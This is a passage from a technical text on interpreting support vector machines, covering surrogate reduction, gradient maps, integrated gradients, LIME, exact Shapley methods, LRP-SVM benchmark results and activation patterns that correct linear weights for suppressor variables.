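Another way to get from hundreds of maps to a handful is to keep a few of the originals and discard the rest. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, treat each per-sample explanation as a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier near one sample. A gradient map gives such a model directly, namely the straight-line prediction

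gᵢ(x) = f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·(x − xᵢ)

They then measure how well each surrogate predicts the classifier's output at every other sample. One of their criteria is coverage, the share of samples for which at least one chosen surrogate is accurate to within a tolerance ε. Another is the average error when each sample uses its best surrogate, and a third combines the two. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds whichever surrogate improves the criterion most until it has k surrogates. This guarantees at least 63% of the best coverage possible with k surrogates. On many of their problems, about five surrogates were enough to approximate the original model well.

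Coverage measures directly how much a reduction loses, because it involves no averaging that could cancel differences. For the four-centre classifier, linear extrapolation from (1, 1) predicts a score of 0.280 at (1, −1), where the true score is −0.748, and −0.188 at (−1, −1), where it is 0.748. By symmetry, no centre's gradient map predicts the score at another centre to within 0.9. With a tolerance of 0.5, each map therefore covers only its own centre, and covering all four centres takes all four maps.

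Surrogates fitted to wider neighbourhoods do better. The function 0.748x₁ gives exactly the right score at both centres with x₂ = 1, and −0.748x₁ does so at both centres with x₂ = −1, so these two surrogates cover all four centres. But 0.748x₂ and −0.748x₂ do equally well if we split the centres by x₁ instead. Seppäläinen and colleagues note that many local surrogates can fit the same sample about equally well. Here, the first pair credits only x₁ and the second only x₂, so full coverage does not determine which feature gets the credit.

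### When an RBF classifier is nearly linear

One map is enough when γ is small, provided that the classifier has a linear part to describe. For small values of γ||xᵢ − x||², the exponential in the kernel is close to a straight line:

k(xᵢ, x) ≈ 1 − γ||xᵢ − x||² = 1 − γ||xᵢ||² − γ||x||² + 2γ xᵢ·x

Multiply by βᵢ and add up the support vectors. The terms 1 and γ||x||² are the same for every support vector, so each is multiplied by Σ βᵢ, which is zero. What remains is

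f(x) ≈ (2γ Σ βᵢxᵢ)·x + b − γ Σ βᵢ||xᵢ||²

This is a linear classifier whose weights, w = 2γ Σ βᵢxᵢ, are its global map. Without the condition Σ βᵢ = 0, the ||x||² term would remain and the gradient would still depend on the sample.

In *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, Keerthi and Lin prove the corresponding result for training. As γ shrinks, the RBF SVM converges to a linear SVM, provided that the penalty constant C grows in proportion to 1/γ and the linear SVM's offset is unique. If C stays fixed while γ shrinks, the SVM eventually assigns everything to the larger class.

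They also suggest a way to tune an RBF SVM with less computation. They first find the best C for a linear SVM, then try only the RBF settings with the corresponding product of C and γ. This took 54 settings instead of 441, and on ten datasets the test error was at most about 1.1 percentage points higher than with the full search. The procedure also helps with explanation because it produces a tuned linear SVM to compare with the RBF one.

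We can see the effect of γ by keeping only two of the four centres, (1, 1) with β = +1 and (−1, 1) with β = −1. The linear weights are (4γ, 0), so the map should point along x₁. With γ = 0.05, the gradient is (0.164, 0) at (1, 1) and (0.134, 0.030) at (1, −1). These directions differ by 12 degrees, so one map would do for both points. With γ = 0.5, the gradients at the same points are (0.271, 0) and (0.037, 0.234), which are 81 degrees apart.

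With all four centres, Σ βᵢxᵢ is zero, so the linear part vanishes however small γ is. The largest remaining term is 16γ²x₁x₂. Its gradient, 16γ²(x₂, x₁), changes sign from corner to corner. Making γ smaller flattens the score without making it linear. A linear SVM trained on the four corners also has zero weights.

The quantity to examine is γ times the squared distance between samples, not γ alone. In the EEG data that Tuckute and colleagues classified, each trial has 1,920 values, standardised within the trial. The squared distance between two trials is therefore 3,840 if they are uncorrelated and 7,680 at most. The SVM trained on single trials had γ = 0.00005, so every similarity lies between 0.68 and 1, and the curved part of each kernel is at most about a tenth of its linear part. Unless the linear parts nearly cancel, that SVM was close to linear, and the single sensitivity map the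 researchers published for it was probably adequate.

The same argument is much weaker for their SVM trained on averaged trials, where γ = 0.00037 gives uncorrelated samples a similarity of 0.24. It is weaker still with scikit-learn's default γ. For standardised features, γ times the squared distance is then typically about 2, which gives a similarity of about 0.14.

### Comparing the directions

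The small-γ argument can justify one map in advance, but comparing the gradients works for any γ. One way to compare them is to put the features on a common scale, compute the gradient at each sample, divide each gradient by its length and average the results. The length of that average, R, is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if the normalized gradients cancel. R² is the average cosine of the angle over all pairs of gradients, including each gradient paired with itself. Unrelated directions give R of roughly 1/√N, or 0.1 for 100 samples.

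For the two-centre example, evaluated at all four corners, R is 0.99 with γ = 0.05 and 0.58 with γ = 0.5. For the four-centre classifier, R is 0. Adding the sample (0.2, 1), which produced the misleading average earlier, raises R only to 0.2.

Saturation may also cause a low R. The gradients at (1, 1) and (2, 2) point in exactly opposite directions, although both samples are in the same corner and class, so a clustering could easily put them in separate groups. It is therefore best to leave saturated samples out of the comparison or to use the gradient of a Parzen probability, which keeps its direction at (2, 2).

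There is no established threshold for R, but the choice usually comes down to these cases:

- **R close to 1.** Use the mean gradient as a global map. Train a linear SVM as well, and if it is about as accurate, use it instead, because its weights hold exactly at every sample.
- **R low, but high within a few groups of samples.** Use one map per group, state how many samples each covers, and check that the groups and their maps reappear when the classifier is trained on different halves of the data. The mutagenicity classifier of Baehrens and colleagues might suit this treatment, with one map for steroids and another for other compounds, since the effect of epoxides differs between them.
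- **R low and no clear groups.** Keep one map per sample. A squared map can still list the features that the classifier uses somewhere in the data, but it should not stand in for the explanation of any particular prediction.

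## Dividing one sample's score among its features

When one map cannot explain the whole dataset, each sample needs its own. The gradient map takes the least computation, but it only describes how the score responds to small changes in the features. Someone who asks why a sample scored 0.355 usually wants to know how much of that score each feature accounts for.

### Why a gradient is not a contribution

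For a linear classifier the division is easy. Multiply each feature by its weight, and the products wⱼxⱼ add up to f(x) − b. The weights are also the gradient, so it is tempting to treat an RBF classifier the same way and multiply each entry of the gradient map by the feature's value. This is called gradient × input. For the four-centre classifier it gives:

| Sample | Score | Gradient × input | Sum |
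|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.748 | (0.234, 0.234) | 0.468 |
| (0.2, 1) | 0.207 | (0.201, 0.065) | 0.266 |
| (2, 2) | 0.355 | (−0.683, −0.683) | −1.37 |

None of the sums equals the score, and at (2, 2) the sum also has the wrong sign. Gradient × input in effect extends the slope at the sample in a straight line back to the origin. At (2, 2), the score is saturated and the gradient points back towards the centres, so the line gives a score of 1.72 at the origin, where the true score is 0.

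### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients repairs the sum by following the actual score instead of a straight-line prediction. It needs a reference point r, often the mean of the data. The share of feature j is

(xⱼ − rⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(r + t(x − r)) dt

In practice, the integral becomes an average:

1. Place evenly spaced points on the straight line from r to x.
2. Compute the gradient map at each point.
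3. Average the maps.
4. Multiply each entry by xⱼ − rⱼ.

The exact shares add up to f(x) − f(r), because integrating the gradient along a path gives the total change in f. On the path from the origin to (2, 2), each feature gets 0.177, half of the score. The integral includes both the positive gradients before the peak and the negative gradients after it.

This requires one gradient map per point on the line. For the sample at (2, 2), with ten points on the line, the shares add up to 0.359 if each point is in the middle of its interval, but only to 0.278 if each is at the far end. Comparing the sum with f(x) − f(r) is therefore a way to check whether there are enough points, and it requires no further gradient maps.

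The choice of reference matters more. For the sample (1, 1), using the origin as reference gives each feature 0.374. With the centre at (1, −1) as reference, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1.495, the whole difference between the two scores. With (−1, 1) as reference, these values are swapped. All three maps are correct, but each explains the difference from a different sample, so a map of this kind means little unless its reference is stated.

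### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, perturbs the sample and fits a linear approximation to the model's outputs, as Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath (2023) summarise it in *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models*. The result is a surrogate. For numerical features, the procedure amounts to generating points z around x, computing their scores, and finding the intercept a and slopes w that minimise

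Σ π(z) [f(z) − a − w·(z − x)]²

where the weight π(z) is larger for points closer to x. The slopes form the map.

If the weighted points form a Gaussian cloud around x with standard deviation s, the slopes of this fit converge to the RBF classifier's average gradient over the cloud as the number of points grows. Averaging an RBF kernel over a Gaussian cloud gives a wider RBF kernel. The slopes therefore converge to the gradient at x of a blurred classifier, in which γ/(1 + 2γs²) replaces γ and the sum of kernels is multiplied by (1 + 2γs²)^(−d/2), where d is the number of features.

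| Cloud width s | γ after blurring | Slopes at (0.2, 1) | Slopes at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the gradient) | 0.5 | (1.007, 0.065) | (−0.341, −0.341) |
| 1 | 0.25 | (0.240, 0.028) | (−0.078, −0.078) |
| 2 | 0.1 | (0.024, 0.004) | (0.006, 0.006) |

At (2, 2), a wide enough cloud reaches past the peak and corrects the signs, but the slopes are then close to zero because a linear function fits two hills and two pits badly. The width also changes the relative importance of the features, and the method doesn't determine which width is right. At (0.2, 1), x₁ looks 15 times as important as x₂ with no blurring, 8 times with s = 1 and 6 times with s = 2.

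LIME is therefore a kind of sensitivity map. It shows how the score responds to changes of about size s, and the products wⱼxⱼ need not add up to the score because the intercept makes up the difference. LIME also takes a lot of computation when there are many features, because fitting d slopes and an intercept without further constraints requires at least d + 1 scores, or 1,921 for the EEG trials of Tuckute and colleagues. Random sampling also makes the map vary from run to run. With an RBF kernel and a Gaussian cloud, the blurred formula gives the same slopes exactly in one pass over the support vectors.

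### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features. Start with no features, add them one at a time in some order, and record how much the score changes as each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If v(S) is the score with only the features in S present, then with two features

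share of x₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

The shares always add up to v(all features) − v(∅). With d features there are 2ᵈ sets S, called coalitions, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 features.

The classifier needs a value for every feature, but the definition doesn't specify how to compute a score when some features are missing. The choice of method changes the features' shares of the score, and there are two main options for RBF classifiers.

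**Setting the kernel factor to 1.** The RBF kernel is a product with one factor per feature, kᵢⱼ = exp(−γ(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²). Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, remove a feature by replacing its factor with 1:

v(S) = Σᵢ βᵢ ∏ kᵢⱼ, with the product over the features j in S

This needs no reference point and no data beyond the support vectors. With no features present, v(∅) = Σ βᵢ, which is zero for an SVM, so the shares add up to f(x) − b.

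With two features, a support vector adds β(k₁ − 1)(1 + k₂)/2 to the share of x₁, and the same expression with k₁ and k₂ swapped to the share of x₂. At (0.2, 1) this gives:

| Centre | β | k₁ | k₂ | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | 0.726 | 1 | −0.274 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | 0.487 | 0.135 | −0.291 | −0.643 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0.726 | 0.135 | 0.155 | 0.746 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.487 | 1 | 0.513 | 0 |

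Each column adds up to 0.1035, half of the score of 0.207, although the gradient with respect to x₁ is 15 times as large as that with respect to the other feature. The two maps are consistent because they measure different things. With either feature missing, the positive and negative centres cancel and the score is zero, so the whole score is a joint effect, which Shapley values split equally. The gradient shows that a much smaller change in x₁ than in the other feature would change the prediction.

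The equal split holds at every sample of the four-centre classifier, so the Shapley map contains no more information than the score itself. This case is extreme, but the Shapley map splits any effect that requires several features at once equally among those features, and it does not show how much of a feature's share came from such effects.

With more features, we need the sum of all products of q factors from the other features, for every q from 0 to d − 1. Call this sum e_q. The share of feature j is then

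Σᵢ βᵢ (kᵢⱼ − 1) Σ_q [q!(d − q − 1)!/d!] e_q

Multiplying out (1 + k₁s)(1 + k₂s)… one bracket at a time gives every e_q as the coefficient of s^q, so the products need not be listed. Mohammadi and colleagues store the partial results for the features before and after each j and reuse them for all the shares. The computation grows with d² times the number of support vectors instead of with 2ᵈ. That is still roughly d times the computation for a gradient map, or about 1,900 times for the EEG trials. The method also requires a kernel that factorises by feature, which rules out RBF kernels whose distance uses a full covariance matrix.

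Exact values are worth computing because estimates from sampled coalitions work poorly with many features. The same paper trained RBF regression models on 1,000 samples, estimated the shares from random coalitions, and summed the relative errors over the features. With 10 features, the total error was about 0.005 after 200 coalitions. With 50 features, it was still above 1 after 10,000 coalitions and only approached 0.05 after 100,000.

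A faster exact method, from Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, replaces the sum over q with an integral. Imagine that each of the other features is present with probability t. Its average factor is then 1 − t + tk, and averaging over t from 0 to 1 produces the Shapley weights:

share of feature j = Σᵢ βᵢ (kᵢⱼ − 1) ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − t + tkᵢₗ) dt, with the product over the features l other than j

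The integrand is a polynomial in t, so evaluating it at d/2 well-chosen values of t, rounded up, gives the integral exactly. Far fewer values are enough for a small error, and the method computes the number in advance. For a tolerance of one millionth, the RBF models in the benchmark needed five or six. With 1,000 features, QuadraSHAP took 0.055 seconds per sample, compared with 79 seconds for the earlier algorithm on the same processor. On RBF SVMs with 5,000 text features, QuadraSHAP took between 1.5 and 24 seconds per text, while the earlier algorithm finished none of the 100 texts within 300 seconds.

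**Averaging over the data.** The other way to remove a feature is to fill in values from the dataset and average the resulting scores. Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *RKHS-SHAP*, show that for product kernels this has a simple form. Instead of replacing the missing factors with 1, replace their product with its average over the data:

v(S) = b + Σᵢ βᵢ (∏ kᵢⱼ over j in S) × (average over the data of the product of the missing factors)

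For the four-centre classifier, averaging over the four centres gives the same equal split as before. The two rules give different results for the two-centre classifier, which has support vectors (1, 1) with β = +1 and (−1, 1) with β = −1. Its score at (1, 1) is 0.865. Setting factors to 1 assigns all of this score to x₁, because x₂ = 1 matches both support vectors exactly and its factors are already 1. Averaging over all four corners assigns 0.678 to x₁ and 0.187 to x₂. Here x₂ receives some of the score because half of the corners have x₂ = −1, far from both support vectors, where scores are closer to zero. Setting factors to 1 compares each feature with a perfect match to every support vector, while averaging compares it with typical values in the data.

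Chau and colleagues also consider a conditional average, which gives more weight to data samples that resemble x in the features that are present. Suppose the score is x₁, with mean zero, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. The plain average gives x₂ no share of the score, because the classifier ignores it, but the conditional average gives it half, because knowing either feature is enough to know the score. The conditional average therefore comes closer to measuring which features carry information, while the plain average reflects how the classifier computes its score.

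RKHS-SHAP evaluates each coalition by formula, but it does not remove the need to go through the coalitions. It takes that part from KernelSHAP, a general-purpose method that fits a linear model as LIME does, except that the inputs are coalitions instead of nearby points. Each coalition gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

where |S| is the number of features in S and C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With these weights, the fitted slopes are exactly the Shapley values if the fit includes every coalition, and estimates if it uses a sample. In a test on 3,000 points from a curved two-feature distribution, the plain version of RKHS-SHAP was exactly as accurate as KernelSHAP and much faster. The conditional version, which has to solve a system of equations for each coalition, beat a rival that assumed Gaussian data. QuadraSHAP also handles the plain average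 exactly, at a cost multiplied by the number of data samples in the average.

### When two Shapley maps disagree

Software that reports "Shapley values" for an SVM may be using any of these removal rules, and their results can differ greatly. Mastropietro and colleagues derived an exact method for RBF SVMs with binary features, such as the presence or absence of a chemical substructure. They trained an SVM on 5,487 features to separate 287 molecules that bind to an adenosine receptor from 287 random ones. The median correlation between their exact Shapley values and KernelSHAP's estimates was only 0.12. They conclude that KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values poorly for this kind of model.

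Sampling error is probably part of the reason, but the two methods also remove features differently. KernelSHAP averaged over 100 training molecules, while the exact method keeps the kernel factors of the present features and sets v(∅) to 0 for every support vector. For the random forest, both the exact method and KernelSHAP averaged over training data, and the correlation was 0.994, so KernelSHAP can evidently handle 5,487 sparse features when both methods define feature removal the same way.

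Even the two exact methods for RBF kernels give different shares. In one of the paper's examples, two binary vectors have two features in common and differ in two others, and with γ = 0.5 the kernel value is 0.368. The method of Mastropietro and colleagues gives 0.25 to each common feature and −0.066 to each differing one. Setting factors to 1, as Mohammadi and colleagues do, gives 0 and −0.316. The gap is 0.25 for all four features, because changing v(∅) from 1 to 0 adds one unit to be shared equally. In an SVM, these extra amounts do not cancel, because the method of Mastropietro and colleagues leaves out features that are absent from both vectors, and their number varies between support vectors. If every feature took part for every support vector, the extra amounts would cancel, since Σ βᵢ = 0.

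For inactive molecules, the features present added a total of +1.46 to the score on average, which counts slightly towards activity. The correct negative prediction came from the constant term of −4.61, so the map could not show which features made a molecule inactive.

### Rewriting the SVM as a network

The methods so far divide the score f itself, including its local maxima and minima. Bley and colleagues first replace f with a function that has the same decision boundary but doesn't saturate, then divide that instead. They build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a technique for neural networks that starts with the output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's amount among the units that feed it. An SVM has no layers, so they had to express its computation as a sequence of layers.

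Let i stand for a support vector of the positive class and l for one of the negative class. For each such pair, the first layer has a unit that compares the sample's squared distances to the two:

zᵢₗ = ||x − xₗ||² − ||x − xᵢ||² + (1/γ) log(αᵢ/αₗ)

The ||x||² terms cancel, so zᵢₗ is linear in x, with weights 2(xᵢ − xₗ). Without the last term, it is zero halfway between the two support vectors. The second layer takes a soft maximum of zᵢₗ over the positive support vectors, and the third takes a soft minimum of the results over the negative ones. A soft maximum is (1/γ) log Σ exp(γz), which is close to the ordinary maximum when one value is clearly the largest. A soft minimum uses −γ instead of γ in the same formula.

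The network's output simplifies. Let P(x) be the sum of αᵢk(xᵢ, x) over the positive support vectors and N(x) the same sum over the negative ones. With b = 0,

g(x) = (1/γ) log(P(x)/N(x))

The SVM's score, P − N, is positive exactly when P/N is above 1, and so exactly when g is positive. The score and g therefore always give the same prediction. A positive b is added to P, and the absolute value of a negative b is added to N.

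Because g depends on a ratio, it avoids saturation in the same way as the Parzen imitation of Baehrens and colleagues. In the four-centre classifier, g rises from 2.65 at (1, 1) to 6.61 at (2, 2), while f falls from 0.748 to 0.355. The product γg is the log-odds of a Parzen estimate that weights each support vector in proportion to its α. But this estimate takes its width and coefficients from the SVM, so there is no σ to choose, and its boundary matches the SVM's exactly.

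### The relevance rule and its cost

To divide g among the features, Bley and colleagues go back through the layers. The pair (i, l) receives

Rᵢₗ = pᵢ pₗ g(x)

where pᵢ is the support vector's portion of P, αᵢk(xᵢ, x)/P(x), and pₗ is the corresponding portion of N. (The general rule has a parameter that makes these portions more or less concentrated, and the researchers recommend setting it to γ, which gives the formula here.) Nearby support vectors therefore count most. The next step treats the portions as constants, replaces g with the linear unit zᵢₗ, and divides that unit as one would divide a linear classifier. Feature j receives

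Σ pᵢ pₗ · 2(xᵢⱼ − xₗⱼ)(xⱼ − η mⱼ), summed over all pairs

where m is the midpoint of the pair. The parameter η, between 0 and 1, moves the reference point from the origin to the midpoint. With η = 0, the rule is gradient × input applied to g. With η = 1, it becomes

Σ pₗ (xⱼ − xₗⱼ)² − Σ pᵢ (xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²

which is how much closer the sample is, in that feature alone, to the positive support vectors than to the negative ones. Bley and colleagues recommend larger values of η for more nonlinear classifiers. If the median distance between samples is 1, η is 0 for γ up to 0.1, 0.4 for γ = 1 and 0.8 for γ = 10.

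Summing over all pairs would be slow, but when η is 0 or 1, the double sum splits into one sum over each class. The map for any other η is a weighted average of those two maps. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two scores, regardless of the number of features.

The shares do not generally add up to g. At (2, 2) each feature gets 4.00, for a total of 7.99, while g = 6.61. The amounts Rᵢₗ add up to g, but this equality is lost when the linear units replace g. With η = 1 and b = 0, the shares add up to g exactly if each class has a single support vector and the two coefficients are equal, and nearly so if one such pair dominates. The shares are also not parts of f and are in units of squared distance, so they are better for ranking one sample's features than for stating how much of the score each feature produced.

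For the two samples used above, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | (0.2, 1) | (2, 2) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (0.201, 0.065) | (−0.683, −0.683) | How does the score divide, if the classifier is linear? |
| Integrated gradients from the origin | (0.123, 0.084) | (0.177, 0.177) | How does the change in score since the reference divide? |
| LIME, s = 1 | (0.240, 0.028) | (−0.078, −0.078) | How does the score respond to changes of about size s? |
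| Shapley values | (0.1035, 0.1035) | (0.177, 0.177) | What does each feature add, averaged over all orders? |
| Relevance rule for g | (0.599, 0.339) | (4.00, 4.00) | In which features is the sample closer to one class's support vectors? |

### Results on 11 datasets

Bley and colleagues included their own method, LRP-SVM, in the pixel-flipping test where squared gradients did badly. They tuned an RBF SVM for each of the 11 datasets and explained up to 300 held-out samples. After removing each feature, they filled in the missing values with plausible ones given the remaining features, and recorded +1 if the prediction was unchanged and −1 if it had flipped. Pixel-flipping has weaknesses of its own. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to its mean and records the change in score. The table gives the average of the +1 and −1 values, so lower is better, and the last column gives the largest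 standard deviation for each dataset.

| Dataset | γ | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Sampled Shapley | LRP-SVM | s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.503 | 0.036 |
| Raisin | 0.3 | 0.646 | 0.606 | 0.617 | 0.601 | 0.611 | 0.020 |
| Rice | 1 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.686 | 0.709 | 0.696 | 0.016 |
| BreastMNIST | 3 | 0.222 | 0.338 | 0.185 | 0.345 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
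| Car Evaluation | 3 | 0.203 | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.058 | 0.021 |
| Catalyst | 3 | −0.043 | −0.047 | −0.186 | −0.040 | −0.116 | 0.077 |
| Concrete | 3 | 0.718 | 0.678 | 0.691 | 0.678 | 0.655 | 0.031 |
| Diabetes Risk | 3 | 0.351 | 0.352 | 0.318 | 0.336 | 0.234 | 0.048 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 3 | 0.589 | 0.586 | 0.494 | 0.587 | 0.354 | 0.039 |
| Real Estate | 10 | 0.573 | 0.428 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.385 | 0.044 |
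| Wine Quality | 10 | 0.460 | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.326 | 0.277 | 0.020 |

LRP-SVM came first on six datasets and second on two. In four of the wins, its margin was clearly larger than the standard deviation. These were on Diabetes Risk, Wine Quality, and two datasets of 784-pixel medical images, BreastMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST. The largest relative gain was on BreastMNIST, where LRP-SVM scored 0.040 and occlusion, the next best method, scored 0.185 (lower is better). Removing one pixel at a time barely changes an image, so occlusion only tests points close to the original.

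It did worse than sampled Shapley values and integrated gradients on Car Evaluation, which has only six features, and worse than occlusion on Catalyst, though by less than the standard deviation. The clearest loss was on Rice, where squared gradients, which did poorly elsewhere, scored 0.647.

On Breast Cancer, the five methods in the table tied. The classifier is almost linear there because γ = 0.01 and the median distance between samples is 1. For a linear classifier with standardised features, gradient × input, integrated gradients from the mean, occlusion and averaging-based Shapley values give the same map, wⱼxⱼ. When γ is this small, there is little reason to use a more complicated method than gradient × input.

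Two details of the set-up favour LRP-SVM. Integrated gradients used only ten points per line and the Shapley values only ten random orders, so both might improve with more computation. But ten orders over 784 pixels require computing thousands of scores per map, while LRP-SVM needs the equivalent of two. The researchers also used pixel-flipping results to derive their rule for η, though on separate synthetic datasets.

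They added the parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones help. Applying gradient × input to g instead of f improved the result on every dataset, and the full relevance rule improved it further, with the largest gains at high γ. With the recommended portions, the rule with η = 0 is identical to gradient × input on g, so the second gain comes entirely from moving the reference point towards the midpoints. Anyone with a fitted SVM can get the first gain by replacing P − N with log(P/N) before differentiating.

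### Using the shares to study a dataset

Per-sample shares can also reveal patterns across a dataset without averaging. Bley and colleagues trained SVMs to separate white wines rated above 5 from those rated below, and plotted each feature's share against its value, with one point per wine. The points lay close to straight lines with γ = 0.0001 but curved with γ = 0.2, and at the larger value moderate amounts of sugar counted most towards a high rating.

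Splitting the wines by salt content showed an interaction between salt and sugar. In wines low in chloride, predicted quality was highest at intermediate sugar levels, but in wines high in chloride, more sugar always lowered it. Acidity also interacted with sugar, raising the predicted quality of sweet wines and lowering that of wines with little sugar. The researchers suggest that sugar makes salty wines taste saltier and that sweetness and acidity balance each other. Both explanations fit earlier taste research, but the plots show only what the SVM learned, and nobody tested the explanations by changing a wine's composition.

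## Correcting a linear classifier's weights for correlated noise

Most of the methods above describe how a classifier computes its score. When several features share noise, this description can be misleading about which features carry information about the class, even for a linear classifier.

### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose one sensor records a signal s that depends on the class, plus unrelated noise d, such as a heartbeat. Another sensor records only the noise:

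x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

This example comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. To put numbers on it, let s be 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class, and let d be 2 or −2 equally often in both classes. There are then four equally common samples:

| Sample | Class | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
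| (3, 2) | positive | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | positive | 1 |
| (1, 2) | negative | −1 |
| (−3, −2) | negative | −1 |

No threshold on x₁ alone classifies all four samples correctly, but subtracting x₂ from x₁ removes the noise and leaves s. The best weights are therefore (1, −1), and a linear SVM trained on these samples with C = 1 has exactly those weights. But x₂ alone carries no information about the class, because it is 2 in half of each class and −2 in the other half. It is a suppressor variable, and a map of the weights makes it look as important as x₁.

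A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature. Haufe and colleagues construct two classes whose means differ only in x₁, with correlated noise in both features. The best linear classifier gives the suppressor, x₂, twice the weight of x₁. In their data, the correlation with the class label is 0.83 for x₁, 0.04 for x₂ and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding et al., 2023) gives a medical example. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of its physiological marker differs between the sexes. A classifier can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex, so it puts weight on sex. A doctor who sees that weight may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk. The researchers add that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors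 distort maps in practice, and that the effect may vary a lot between fields.

### Deriving the activation pattern

Weights describe how to combine the features to recover the signal. Haufe and colleagues turn this around and ask how strongly the recovered signal appears in each feature. Let ŝ = w·x be the classifier's output without its offset, and shift every feature to have mean zero. They then write each sample as

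x = aŝ + ε

where a is the activation pattern, with one number per feature, and ε is the remainder, which has to be uncorrelated with ŝ. The pattern follows in three steps:

1. Multiply both sides by ŝ and average over the samples. The ε term vanishes, leaving Cov(x, ŝ) = a var(ŝ).
2. Because ŝ = w·x, Cov(x, ŝ) is also equal to Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features.
3. Divide by var(ŝ) to get a = Σₓw / var(ŝ).

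If a model has several linearly independent outputs, its weights form a matrix W with one column per output. The same steps then give

A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

where Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. With a single output, dividing by var(ŝ) only rescales the map, so Σₓw = Cov(x, w·x) is enough.

In the example, x₁ has variance var s + var d. The variance of x₂ and the covariance of the two features are both var d. With weights (1, −1), the pattern is

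Σₓw = (var s + var d − var d, var d − var d) = (var s, 0)

For the four samples this is (1, 0), so all the credit goes to x₁.

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 samples and 64 features, and measured how well each map correlated with the true signal pattern. The weights of three versions of logistic regression reached correlations of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76, while the corresponding activation patterns all reached between 0.96 and 0.99. The version that reached 0.65 sets many weights to zero, so a sparse weight map is not necessarily correct.

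The covariance between each feature and the class label did as well as the activation patterns. The two are the same up to scale for some classifiers, including least-squares regression and linear discriminant analysis, which computes its weights from the class means and a shared covariance matrix. In both, the weights contain the inverse of Σₓ, and multiplying by Σₓ cancels it. Examining each feature separately, without a classifier, therefore gives the same information as their activation patterns. This equivalence is not exact for SVMs or for classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights.

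### When the pattern credits noise

The derivation assumes that each feature is a linear mixture of signal and noise, and that the noise is uncorrelated with the estimated signal ŝ. The formula for a ensures that they are uncorrelated for any weights, so it returns a map even for a useless classifier. But ŝ may not be the true signal, and if it still contains noise, features that record only noise will covary with it.

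Lowering C in the linear SVM has this effect on the four samples:

| C | Weights | Samples correct | Activation pattern, Σₓw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 4 | (1, 0) |
| 0.3 | (0.6, −0.4) | 4 | (1.4, 0.8) |
| 0.05 | (0.2, 0) | 2 | (1, 0.8) |

At C = 0.3, the SVM cancels only two thirds of the noise, and the pattern gives x₂ more than half as much credit as x₁. At C = 0.05, the SVM gives x₂ zero weight, but the pattern still gives it 80% as much credit as x₁. Several offsets fit equally well at C = 0.05, and the table uses b = 0.

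Haufe and colleagues suggest using the classifier's accuracy on new data to judge whether its pattern is worth interpreting. Low accuracy would reveal the problem at C = 0.05 but not at C = 0.3, where the classifier still labels all four samples correctly. The covariance of each feature with the class label is therefore worth computing too. Here it is (1, 0) for every C, and its difference from the pattern reveals the leftover noise.

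Assuming linearity has a physical basis in EEG, because the voltages from different brain sources add up at the scalp. Haufe and colleagues used this to check patterns on a real recording from a volunteer resting with closed eyes. They extracted five brain rhythms and compared the activation pattern and weights for each with the voltages that a single small source in the brain would produce. The activation patterns correlated with these voltages at 0.96 to 0.98, but the weights at only 0.27 to 0.56. Linearity is not guaranteed for other kinds of data, such as the chemical measurements of a wine.

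### Which methods credit the suppressor

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the output of common attribution methods on a slightly more general version of this problem, where the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. The table shows the results of applying the main methods to the classifier x₁ − x₂. Methods that need a sample use (3, 2), which has a score of 1. The noise d is now normally distributed, still with a variance of 4.

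| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients from the mean | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley values, plain average | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley values, conditional average | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Permutation importance | 10 | 8 |
| Nearest counterfactual | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| FIRM | 0.45 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row. Permutation importance shuffles one feature across the samples and measures the increase in error, which here is the squared difference between score and label. The nearest counterfactual is the smallest change that takes the sample to the decision boundary. FIRM, the feature importance ranking measure, computes the average score for each value of a feature and measures how much those averages vary.

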